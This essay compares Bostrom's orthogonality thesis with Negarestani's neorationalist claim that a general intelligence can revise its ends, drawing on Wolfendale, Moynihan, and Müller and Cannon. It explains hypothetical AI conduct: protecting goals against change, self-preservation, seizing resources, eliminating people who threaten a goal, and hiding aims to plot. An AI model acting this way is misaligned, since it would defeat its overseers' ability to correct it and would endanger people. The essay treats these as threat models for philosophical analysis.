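# Reza Negarestani's neorationalism and the orthogonality thesis

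## What do the orthogonality thesis and neorationalism each claim?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and stated the thesis in 2012. Neorationalism is a current in recent philosophy that defines mind by the capacity to give reasons, ask for them and answer to them. Its main figures are Reza Negarestani, Peter Wolfendale and Ray Brassier. The two conflict over whether a mind far more capable than ours could keep a trivial goal forever. Bostrom thinks it could, and that such a mind might care only about calculating more decimals of pi. Negarestani holds that only an agent that gives and answers to reasons has general intelligence, and that such an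 agent can revise its own ends.

### Bostrom's thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins by warning against anthropomorphism. Bostrom argues that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains are nearly identical. An alien that had evolved might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not. Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of one whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

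Bostrom states the thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By "intelligence" he means instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from richer notions of rationality on which some goals would themselves count as irrational. An agent is intelligent in his sense to the degree that it finds good means to its ends, whatever those ends are.

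Bostrom admits that a few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He considers these constraints too weak to undermine the main idea.

The orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field) could easily give it a chosen goal. Nor does the thesis include an estimate of which goals are likely. Bostrom thinks a machine that values only the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering, and the thesis could be true even if that claim were false.

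Other writers have used the same name for stronger claims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, and building it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. The strong form would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only because it was unable to reflect on how pointless paperclips are.

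Discussions of AI risk often treat the thesis as a statistical claim that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals, perhaps partly because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". This reading easily leads to the conclusion that a superintelligence will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human life. Bostrom's argument does not support that conclusion, because a design can be possible and still be so hard to reach that nobody ever builds it. The odds depend on what developers try to build and how well their methods work. Evidence that intelligent systems tend to acquire decent goals would therefore count against the statistical claim but not against Bostrom's thesis. To refute his thesis, a critic has to show that a large class of combinations of intelligence and goals is impossible in principle.

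### Hume and the motivating power of belief

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it to act on them. Bostrom answers by drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that it is raining will not lead someone to pick up an umbrella unless they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could acquire every true belief without having to change its final goals.

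Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom does not rest the thesis on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motives its beliefs supply.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, so that an agent could plan superbly and never acquire them.
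- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Bostrom offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a system of this kind.

He gives each of these possibilities about a sentence and does not argue at length that they are real. A critic would have to rule them out.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Taken alone, the orthogonality thesis gives no forecast of what an agent will do. Bostrom gets his forecasts from a companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, he argues, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

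- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can help to bring its goal about;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals from being changed;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

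These tendencies have exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom compares it to the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. But a goal that seems modest can also lead an agent to acquire many resources. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about. Bostrom's worry about safety comes from combining the two theses. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi could have reason to take resources that people depend on, and to eliminate people if they threatened its project.

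Goal-content integrity is the item on the list that bears most directly on neorationalism. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. What it does later will depend on the final goals it has later.
3. If it still has its present goal at that time, it is more likely to act in ways that achieve it.
4. It chooses among its options now, including any that would alter its goals, by how well they serve the goal it has now.
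5. So it has a reason now to prevent the alteration.

Step 4 just applies instrumental rationality to the agent's own goals. The argument covers only final goals, and Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its intermediate goals routinely as it learns more. He considers goal-content integrity more fundamental, in a sense, than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies may care little about any particular copy as long as something with its goals continues to exist.

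Suppose a paperclip-making agent expects to make 1,000 clips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches to making staples. It may also expect the switch to produce an enormous number of staples, but staples are worth nothing to it when it decides, so it compares 1,000 clips with 10 and refuses. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now.

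Bostrom gives four reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. First, it may want to signal that it is trustworthy. An agent that adopts keeping its agreements as a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that a less trustworthy agent would miss. Second, others may have preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent could have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Third, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that acts from compassion. Fourth, if some part of its goals takes many resources to store and will hardly ever matter, it may delete that part to free those resources.

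Suppose, in the paperclip case, that a trading partner offers 1,500 clips in advance if the agent will switch to staples. The agent now expects 1,510 clips from switching and 1,000 from refusing, so it switches, but it still chooses by counting clips. In the other exceptions too, the agent changes its goals because its existing goals give it a reason to, and it never concludes that a goal was mistaken.

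Bostrom grants that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and that some people may want to change their goals to make them more consistent with one another.

### The neorationalists

Inconsistency of this kind is central to Wolfendale's view of freedom. In *The Revenge of Reason*, a short account of his 2025 essay collection of the same name, Wolfendale (2026) describes people pulled between conflicting desires until they discover that they cannot satisfy them all. He thinks freedom lies in how they respond. He values reason for the capacity to revise the rules by which we think and live, including any desire, principle or project a person has. In his view, people construct the self through this revision rather than uncover an authentic self that was already there.

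Wolfendale is an independent philosopher from the North East of England. According to Glass Bead's *Peter Wolfendale*, he completed his doctorate at the University of Warwick in 2011, and his main influences include Kant and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Urbanomic's notice for *The Revenge of Reason* presents the collection, which has prefaces by Brassier and Negarestani, as his vision for neorationalism.

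Negarestani, born in 1977, came to the same philosophers by a longer route. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, an interview with Fabio Gironi, he recalls growing up in the Iranian city of Shiraz during the Iran–Iraq war and says he studied systems engineering because it looked closer to philosophy than the alternatives. He made his name with *Cyclonopedia* (2008), a mixture of horror fiction and theory, then turned to systematic philosophy, with Sellars and the logician Rudolf Carnap among his models. His main work on mind is *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). Robin Mackay, who edited the book, discusses its themes with Negarestani in *Reengineering Philosophy* and says it begins with the question of what it would mean to speak philosophically of an artificial general intelligence with capacities at least equal to ours. Thomas Moynihan, in *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*,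 reads the book as a case for treating such an intelligence as a task to take up rather than a doom.

### Reasons, causes and commitments

Negarestani and Wolfendale both rely on a contrast between causes and reasons. Sellars develops this contrast in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) through the report "This is green". Green objects could reliably cause a device to produce those words, much as heat causes a thermometer's reading to rise, but he denies that this would be enough for knowledge. A person who knows that an object is green must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green objects in standard conditions. Sellars concludes that to call a state knowledge is not to describe it empirically but to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

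The contrast also separates norms from regularities. A norm is a standard by which a thought or an act can be correct or incorrect. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but it does not follow a rule. Sellars argues that a person follows a rule in the proper sense only if their knowledge or belief that the circumstances call for an action helps cause them to do it.

Yudkowsky describes a paperclip agent that calculates only the answers to factual questions, such as how many clips an action would produce, even when it rewrites its own code. In his account, it does not disagree with people about what is valuable, because it does not evaluate that at all. But Sellars finds norms even in his own example, which is a simple factual report.

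None of this requires anything supernatural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars thought that people acquire the relevant habits and dispositions piecemeal, through ordinary causes, and can rightly be described as knowing things once they have enough of those habits, suitably connected. He also held that science is rational because it corrects itself and can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once". Wolfendale's account of revision has the same structure, but it covers desires and projects as well as beliefs.

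Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, starts from what people do when they talk. On his account, making a claim is a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it. Understanding the claim means knowing what else it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Someone who says that a ball is red all over is also committed to its being coloured, and if she adds that it is green all over, she has to give up one of the two claims. A loudspeaker that plays the same two sentences has nothing to withdraw because it has made no commitment. Brandom says that psychologists and AI researchers study how a creature or a machine might manage to use concepts, while philosophers ask what counts as using them.

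In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) applies the idea of commitment to practical aims as well as to claims. People can't foresee all the consequences of a commitment, so they have to keep updating it as the consequences come to light. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), Negarestani adds that a commitment is more than an impulse of the will because it brings further obligations. He considers being human a commitment of this kind. Anyone who works it out fully will have to revise what "human" means, a position he calls inhumanism. On this view, human beings are distinctive because they have certain abilities, including the ability to acknowledge a law and not merely be subject to it. Negarestani defines these abilities by their function, not by the biological structure that supports them, so his definition does not restrict them to human bodies.

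## Why does Negarestani think a general intelligence can revise its ends?

Negarestani holds that an agent with general intelligence must be able to ask whether its own aims are justified, and that an agent able to ask this cannot have permanently fixed aims. The steps of the argument come from several texts. Put in order, they are:

1. An artificial general intelligence has at least all the theoretical and practical abilities of a human agent. Negarestani, in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, defines the term this way.
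2. These abilities include acknowledging norms, which is more than behaving as the norms require. In the first part of *The Labor of the Inhuman*, Negarestani uses this ability to distinguish rational minds from merely sentient ones.
3. A commitment brings further commitments, and when some of these turn out to be incompatible, the agent has an obligation to revise them. Negarestani argues for this in the second part of the same essay.
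4. Only reason can assess or revise reason, so the origin of a commitment cannot exempt it from revision. This is the autonomy of reason, also from the second part.
5. An agent's goals are among the commitments it can revise. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani applies this to machines: if they can use concepts, draw practical inferences and act autonomously, their ideals will be open to correction by reason. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, quotes the passage, which is on page 397.
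6. So an artificial general intelligence cannot have fixed goals. In a sentence that Moynihan quotes from the same page, Negarestani writes that such an agent can have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers originally wired it to maximize paperclips.

### From rules to revision

A chess player who moves a bishop diagonally treats the rule as binding and can recognise an illegal move, including her own. She can also ask whether the rule is a good one and propose another. Negarestani reserves the word "rationality" for this way of relating to a rule. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that if people could follow a rule only by first consulting another rule about how to apply it, they would never get started. Norms therefore exist in what people do before anyone puts them into words. Putting them into words makes them easier to criticise.

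When two commitments conflict, one has to change. This differs from a conflict between forces, where a stone pulled in two directions moves along a line between them and nothing has gone wrong. For example, a hospital might commit itself to treating patients in order of arrival and to preventing avoidable deaths. If someone having a heart attack arrives behind twenty people with sprained ankles, the staff cannot keep both commitments as they stand. They might decide to apply the first only to patients who can safely wait. Negarestani describes this reasoning as non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that the earlier premises supported. A revised commitment may therefore barely resemble the original.

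Negarestani accepts that reasoning has natural and social causes, but argues that these causes do not settle whether an inference is correct. This autonomy of reason is easiest to see in his reply to sceptics who say we should not trust our reasoning because evolution or social power produced it. These sceptics are themselves offering a reason and expect it to count. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, as Le reports, Negarestani calls such an opponent a "greedy sceptic", who denies that we know anything while confidently presenting a theory of how things are. The causes of a goal would likewise not settle whether an agent should keep it, even if they include a designer who installed it.

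In *The Labor of the Inhuman*, Negarestani concludes from this that an agent ought to update any commitment that prevents revision, and discard the commitment if it cannot be updated. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's goal-content integrity, which gives an agent a reason to block changes to its final goals. Negarestani would count such blocking as a fault.

### "To be free one must be a slave to reason"

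This sentence, from the second part of the essay, reverses Hume's famous claim that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions, though Negarestani does not name Hume there. If desires alone supply our ends, an agent that wants paperclips may reason badly about how to get them, but wanting them is not contrary to reason.

Negarestani thinks an agent is free when it binds itself to reasons, not when it has no constraints. In his view, an agent that can only act on its impulses is the real slave, because it cannot acknowledge a norm and ask whether to comply. Binding itself to reasons exposes everything an agent is committed to, including its picture of itself, to revision. He defines both intelligence and the course of freedom as maintaining and improving what is good and giving "the pursuit of the better" its own autonomy.

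The reversal gives reason authority over ends, but the argument from conflict only partly supports this. If two commitments are incompatible, at least one has to change, but the incompatibility doesn't determine which. The hospital could instead have resolved its conflict by deciding that avoidable deaths matter less than the queue. To criticise that decision, Negarestani needs a standard of better and worse as well as a test for consistency. He looks for such a standard in *Intelligence and Spirit*.

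### Mind as an activity

The book starts from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what it does rather than what it consists of. In the second part of *What Is Philosophy?*, published by e-flux, Negarestani asks the question behind artificial general intelligence: if certain mechanisms carry out thinking in us, how could something else carry it out? The functions that interest him are, unusually, practices such as making or challenging a claim, which people can perform correctly or incorrectly. He thinks these practices break down into simpler abilities that do not yet involve reasons, and that a machine could in principle acquire those abilities and build on them.

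In a conversation at the book's launch in New York in November 2018, Negarestani and Mackay discuss how he ranks three things that people often call by one name. At the bottom are intelligent behaviours, such as solving a problem or recognising a pattern, which are common in nature and which algorithms can often reproduce. Next is mind, which organises experience so that an agent has a world it can understand and make judgements about. At the top is intelligence, which decides what to think and how to use the capacities of mind, and can also change those capacities. Much of what Bostrom calls intelligence would belong at the lowest level of this ranking. Negarestani gives the example of a machine with the narrow task of making coffee people like, and asks why a general intelligence would want to do that.

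Negarestani says that the levels differ in kind, and that adding more learning algorithms will not produce standards for judging and revising. Mackay asks whether "mindedness" is then an extra magical ingredient. Negarestani replies that it is a way of organising many processes. Each judgement depends on a web of others, as in Brandom's example of the red ball, and no single specialised algorithm can supply that web. He does think computation can capture it, provided researchers use several levels of description and several models of computation.

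### Kanzi's education

Negarestani also holds that a mind needs a community and a public language. Much of the book defends this with a thought experiment about an artificial child, an idea he takes from Alan Turing. The child's name is Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned to use an artificial language. Le follows its education stage by stage:

- At first Kanzi is an automaton with sensors and some preset goals, such as self-preservation. In a scene borrowed from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it detects a fuzzy grey item (a monkey) coming out from behind a bush and moving towards a black slab. It has a position in space and remembers one impression after another, so it can anticipate what comes next, but it has no concept of a monkey or of itself.
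- It then gets a device for making sounds and the company of two automata, Sue and Matata, that can already think and talk. They make a certain sound when the grey item goes behind the slab, and Kanzi learns to attach the sound to its own awareness of the event.
- Sue and Matata see things from other positions, and some of their reports contradict Kanzi's impressions. Kanzi begins to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and to consider what it would have seen from elsewhere.
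- Its sounds break up into separate units that it can recombine. An animal's alarm call may go reliably with predators without indicating what kind of predator is near or where it is. With recombinable symbols, Kanzi can report that the grey item was there and is now next to the slab.
- Finally, it learns which claims follow from which. If it calls something red and Sue shows that the colour is red mixed with blue, it has to withdraw the claim and draw the conclusions that go with purple.

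In the first stage, Kanzi's goals are settings that affect its behaviour. By the last stage, Kanzi can state an aim, and Sue can ask what justifies it. The practice that lets Kanzi correct a claim about a colour would also let it correct a claim about what is worth doing, and so revise its ends.

To revise its ends, an intelligence also needs a standard of better and worse. Negarestani holds that intelligence always involves "making something better", a phrase Moynihan quotes from page 399. Moynihan explains that to judge objectively is to measure a judgement against what would be good, and that whatever counts as good allows for something better. Negarestani connects this with Plato's *Republic*, in which the mind climbs from shadows and guesswork to true opinions about visible things, then to the Forms and finally to the Good. According to Le, Negarestani identifies the Good with the climb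 itself, in which the world and the mind become more intelligible as thinkers separate what any mind requires from what merely happens to be true of theirs. Brassier, in a comment on Urbanomic's page for the book, describes this ascent as a path to both political and cognitive emancipation.

Ends of this kind differ from most goals in the literature on AI risk because no one can finish pursuing them. An agent can finish making 32 paperclips, but a judge who has given one just verdict still has to be just in the next case. However, a pursuit can be endless without being worthy, since a machine could go on improving its paperclips forever. Negarestani would have to show that striving for intelligibility rules this out. The inference from "good allows for better" does not show this, because it holds for any standard.

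### Against the usual picture of superintelligence

Negarestani uses this account of mind to criticise common ideas about superintelligence. On page 15 of the book, in a passage that Le quotes, he calls superintelligence a "myth" that comes from treating mind as unconstrained information processing. He argues that if any information processing were enough for a mind, even a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese could have one, and the word "mind" would explain nothing. This objection works against people who find mind everywhere, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which a rock lacks.

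His second criticism, from pages 107 and 108, is more damaging. Stories about superintelligence usually describe an agent that acts autonomously, appraises and revises values, organises its pursuit of goals and improves itself. Negarestani argues that all of this presupposes self-knowledge, which the stories leave unexplained. A machine that plots against people has to distinguish what it knows from what they know, and to represent its own aims well enough to hide them. In his talk on the toy model, Negarestani includes threats and plotting among the abilities that would require a machine to reproduce the functions of a human mind. On this view, a machine without self-knowledge cannot scheme, and a machine with the kind of self-knowledge people have can also question its aims. This leaves a third case, in which the machine represents its own goals accurately, as facts about a system whose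 behaviour it needs to predict, but never asks whether they are justified. Negarestani would deny that this is self-knowledge in his sense, but that does not settle whether it would be enough for scheming.

The book's appendix attacks the idea that general intelligence is just very good induction, the drawing of conclusions about new cases from past ones. An essay by Negarestani in Glass Bead makes the same case, beginning with Hume's problem. Deduction preserves truth but adds nothing to its premises, while induction goes beyond them and so can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Past observations therefore cannot guarantee anything about the future. Nelson Goodman made the problem worse with the word "grue", which describes something that is green before a certain date, say 2050, and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds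 are grue" equally well, and no purely formal rule picks out the first. Goodman explained our preference by the long history of "green" in our language. That suits Negarestani because it makes good induction depend on a shared language, although a designer could also build the preference into a machine directly.

The most technical argument comes from Hilary Putnam. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by making the next digit 0 whenever the program gives 1 a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The program never learns this sequence, although another program could generate it by running the first and applying this rule. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Some researchers hope to rescue induction by preferring simpler hypotheses, as in Ray Solomonoff's theory, which favours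 continuations of the data that a short program can produce. Negarestani replies that the proof of this method's reliability is circular, because it assumes that the data come from a source of the kind the method can handle.

Negarestani recommends combining induction with deduction and with abduction, which is reasoning to a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. This is sensible, but it does not escape Putnam's argument. Every computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it, whatever mix of methods it uses, and Negarestani thinks that computation can capture conceptual thought. The general intelligence he describes would therefore fail on some sequences too. The argument rules out a universal learner, but a machine could fall far short of that and still predict and plan much better than people do.

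In the passages that Moynihan and Le quote, Negarestani mentions the paperclip maximizer but not the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonalist" is Moynihan's word. Le presents the appendix as a criticism of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the essay in Glass Bead does list Yudkowsky's programme among the inductivist approaches, along with the work of Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. Negarestani thus usually criticizes the picture of intelligence that often accompanies the thesis. The claim about fixed goals on page 397 is the exception, since it directly contradicts the thesis if "intelligence" means the same thing in both.

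### Does general problem-solving need a community?

Le, who defends the philosopher Nick Land against Negarestani, doubts that Kanzi's education reveals the conditions of all intelligence. He suggests that language and social life may produce only one kind of intelligent system among many. He points to connectionist models, in which complex behaviour arises from the links between simple units without explicit rules. He also argues that if thinking combines several methods of inquiry, as Negarestani's appendix claims, then other combinations may be possible, and some may not depend on conversation. A reviewer for Triple Ampersand (2019) is more sympathetic and credits the book with avoiding many of the traps of computational theories of mind, but warns that readers have to suspend judgement until the whole account is complete.

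Le's doubt is serious because of the form of the thought experiment. Kanzi's story can make it plausible that certain capacities, acquired in a certain order, would be enough for a mind, but showing that nothing else would be enough takes a further argument. Negarestani finds one in the difference between how things seem and how they are, which Kanzi learns from companions who disagree with it. Yet a solitary robot that expects a solid floor and falls through it also has evidence that its map was wrong. Negarestani could answer that the fall merely causes the robot to change its map, and that the change counts as a correction only by a standard that others share. This may be right about what a mind is, but it gives no reason to expect the robot to be worse at finding its way around.

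Language models don't fit neatly with either side's view. They gain much of their skill by learning to predict text, which a reader of the appendix would not expect, but a community of speakers wrote that text.

### Does being able to revise an end mean that one will?

The two quotations from page 397 differ in strength. In the one Le gives, the ideals of reasoning machines are "susceptible" to correction, while in the one Moynihan gives, such a machine cannot have fixed goals at all. They are compatible if "fixed" means "impossible to revise". A monk who could leave his order does not have a fixed vocation in that sense, even if he stays all his life and it would be reasonable to predict that he will.

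To change an end, an agent needs an occasion and a motive as well as the ability. In *The Labor of the Inhuman*, the occasion is a conflict between commitments. People run into such conflicts constantly because they care about many things. An agent with one well-defined final goal might never find that goal in conflict with anything else it values. It would revise its beliefs and plans only to serve the goal.

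It is harder to say what would motivate an intelligence to revise its ends. Negarestani distinguishes what ought to happen from what does, so on his own account an obligation to revise does not predict revision. He complains that some strains of Marxism gave up updating their commitments long ago, and adds that being human does not guarantee that anyone will follow through on what it commits them to. At the launch, Mackay asked whether a thirst for the Good is enough to drive an intelligence, given that human intelligence grew out of blind strivings. Negarestani called the question of drive a pseudo-problem, on the grounds that AI research should begin by listing the conditions for having a mind, and told those who demand emotions of machines to grow up. On the origins of human intelligence, he said that natural processes condition thought without piloting it. His reply explains how an agent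 can come to question the drives it started with, but not why an agent with no wish to question them would begin.

Mackay's introduction to the conversation suggests another answer, that intelligence ceases to exist once it stops expanding and transforming itself. An agent that refused to examine its ends would then no longer count as intelligent, so a general intelligence with a permanently fixed goal would be impossible by definition. But such an agent could keep all its skill at engineering and planning, and use it to pursue the goal it had refused to examine.

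## Does the argument refute the orthogonality thesis?

Wolfendale starts from much the same premises as Negarestani but reaches a more modest conclusion about machines. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018), where he places himself beside Negarestani and Brassier, he argues that whatever makes human bodies into responsible persons could do the same for quite alien ones. He also thinks the mind is computational, so he has no objection in principle to a machine that chooses its own ends. But he doubts that a machine must be able to choose its ends to be very capable.

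### Agents and persons

In *Geist in the machine*, an essay for Aeon, Wolfendale (2026) distinguishes agents from persons. A thermostat "decides" to turn on the boiler only by analogy. A crow that makes a hook to scoop up grubs and a chess program that sacrifices its queen to lure an opponent into checkmate come closer to reasoning. Both use what they have to reach a set goal, and Wolfendale identifies this kind of planning with instrumental rationality. A person also reasons about which goals to pursue.

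He calls the capacity to question one's own motivations autonomy. He thinks an autonomous agent has many projects, preferences and principles, and revises them when they conflict, because two other ways of understanding autonomy fail. Someone who tried to choose all their priorities at once, free of every influence from biology or society, would have no reasons to choose by, so the choice would be arbitrary. If they instead let one priority, such as pleasure or survival, settle everything else, they would not be choosing, because nature or upbringing would have fixed that priority.

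Wolfendale illustrates this with a story told by Jonathan Gorard, a mathematical physicist. Gorard had always been the quickest person in the room until he struggled with a problem that a fellow student solved immediately. He concluded that he was not the person he had taken himself to be, and felt free to work on applied problems that interested him more. He had dropped an end that depended on a mistaken picture of himself, rather than finding a better means to it.

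A machine that cares only about paperclips has a single priority that settles everything else, so on this account it is neither autonomous nor a person. Wolfendale does not argue that such a machine is impossible. He separates autonomy from wisdom, which includes recasting a problem when the first attempt fails, and from creativity, the invention of new rules. In the Aeon essay, he expects machines to become more creative and thinks they may become wise, but adds that neither capacity entails autonomy.

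This is Wolfendale's main difference from Negarestani, who holds that a machine with the full range of human conceptual abilities cannot have fixed goals. Strictly speaking, the two claims are compatible, since the full range would include autonomy. But Wolfendale allows for a machine that rethinks problems and invents methods without asking what they are for, which is close to the machine Bostrom describes. He also expects revision to lead different minds in different directions, whereas Negarestani thinks of it as an ascent towards the Good.

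Wolfendale criticises Bostrom in the essay but never mentions the orthogonality thesis. He objects to the assumption that agents maximise utility, a numerical measure of how much they prefer each outcome. He argues that people's preferences are incomplete and changeable, and that most human actions do not optimise anything. Someone who goes for a walk is rarely looking for the best possible walk. In his view, the assumption of maximisation is what makes the pursuit of power seem inevitable.

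This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that every capable agent must seek power. Bostrom himself expects only that many agents will do so in a wide range of situations. The objection does little to refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. The thesis requires only that a highly capable agent with a fixed goal could exist, and that could be true even if nearly all minds were as unsystematic as ours.

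### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In a footnote to his review, Moynihan writes that an outlook like the one behind Bostrom's definition of intelligence will lead "inevitably, to maximizer fears". His argument depends on two senses of "possible". In one, a thing is possible if it could happen, and in the other, if it is consistent with a standard. A lawyer who says that a court can't convict someone without a trial is using the second sense, so a court that does it anyway hasn't proved her wrong.

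Moynihan thinks that a theory of mind which keeps only the first sense provides no way to rank one judgement as better than another, only as more powerful or part of a larger number. An intelligence described this way can only increase some quantity, so people imagine it covering the world with paperclips. He concludes that worries about superintelligences that are "quantitative giants, yet axiological dwarfs" (enormously capable, but with worthless values) are probably overwrought.

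However, the maximizing in Bostrom's examples comes from the goals, which his definition of intelligence does not restrict. An instrumentally rational agent could have a goal it can never complete, such as judging every case fairly, or one it can, such as counting the sand on one island. Instrumental reasoning also deals with hypothetical cases. The paperclip agent that Yudkowsky describes works out how many clips *would* result from a policy, including policies it will never adopt. Moynihan could reply that this is still prediction and not judgement. But he also allows that a machine might predict from huge bodies of data far better than people can and still lack a mind in his sense, which is much of what Bostrom's thesis requires.

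Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find the ambiguity in the argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

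They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, which people imagine as something like a human mind with more of everything. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which people imagine as a system that finds ways to reach a given goal and does not reflect on it. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

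Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. They find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence, because a general intelligence could think about its goals as people do. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see the project as pointless. A defender of the thesis might say that intelligent agents cannot or do not reflect on their goals, never revise them as a result, or never act on the revision. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision.

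The word "sometimes" matters because, as with Negarestani's argument, an agent that can revise its goal might not do so. Bostrom's thesis is also compatible with many agents revising their goals. Müller and Cannon say the thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's formulation is about which goals an agent can have, and an agent might examine its goal carefully and keep it.

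Their other option is to read both premises as being about instrumental intelligence. They grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but ask how it would become dangerous. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person but threatens no one, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. They ask what would have to change for such a system to act outside the game.

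One answer is that instrumental intelligence can itself be broad. Müller and Cannon quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A system that met this definition to a very high degree would be general in the problems it could handle and still instrumental in how it treated its goals, so it could make both premises true. Müller and Cannon suspect that it would also need to understand people, including their ethical reflection. But a historian can explain why a medieval court thought trial by ordeal was fair without coming to think so herself, and a machine might similarly understand people's ethical views without sharing them.

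### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom anticipated the charge that his concept of intelligence leaves out something important about reason. He illustrates the difference between intelligence and richer notions of rationality with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day.

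Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. If this man needs a painful operation, he can compare surgeons, study the research and predict exactly how much it will hurt, but if the operation is on a Tuesday, he won't pay anything in advance for an anaesthetic. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore highly intelligent in the sense the orthogonality thesis requires.

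Negarestani's account works better on this man than on the paperclip agent. When Tuesday arrives, the man cares about his pain like anyone else and wishes he had paid for the anaesthetic. His attitudes on Monday and Tuesday conflict, so he has something to reconcile. An agent that always wants as many paperclips as possible has no such conflict between its attitudes at different times.

Bostrom extends his reply to morality. There may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* suggests that such facts would rule out a large share of the combinations Bostrom thinks possible. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts fully. Leonard Dung (2024) concludes that a superintelligence need not be moral. The neorationalists' argument is different, because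 an agent could revise its ends for reasons and still end up with immoral ones.

Bostrom says he focuses on instrumental rationality because it is the concept most relevant to predicting what different systems would do. A system could fail a demanding test of rationality and still be powerful. This is a strong reply to Moynihan, and to Negarestani's argument about what deserves to be called a mind. But it requires Bostrom to assume that the faculties he leaves out are not needed for great planning ability, and defining his terms does not establish this.

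### Can any goal be plugged in?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, gives one reason to think that planning ability and goals can be separated. In its standard form, an agent works out the expected utility of each available action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies these two numbers for every outcome and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

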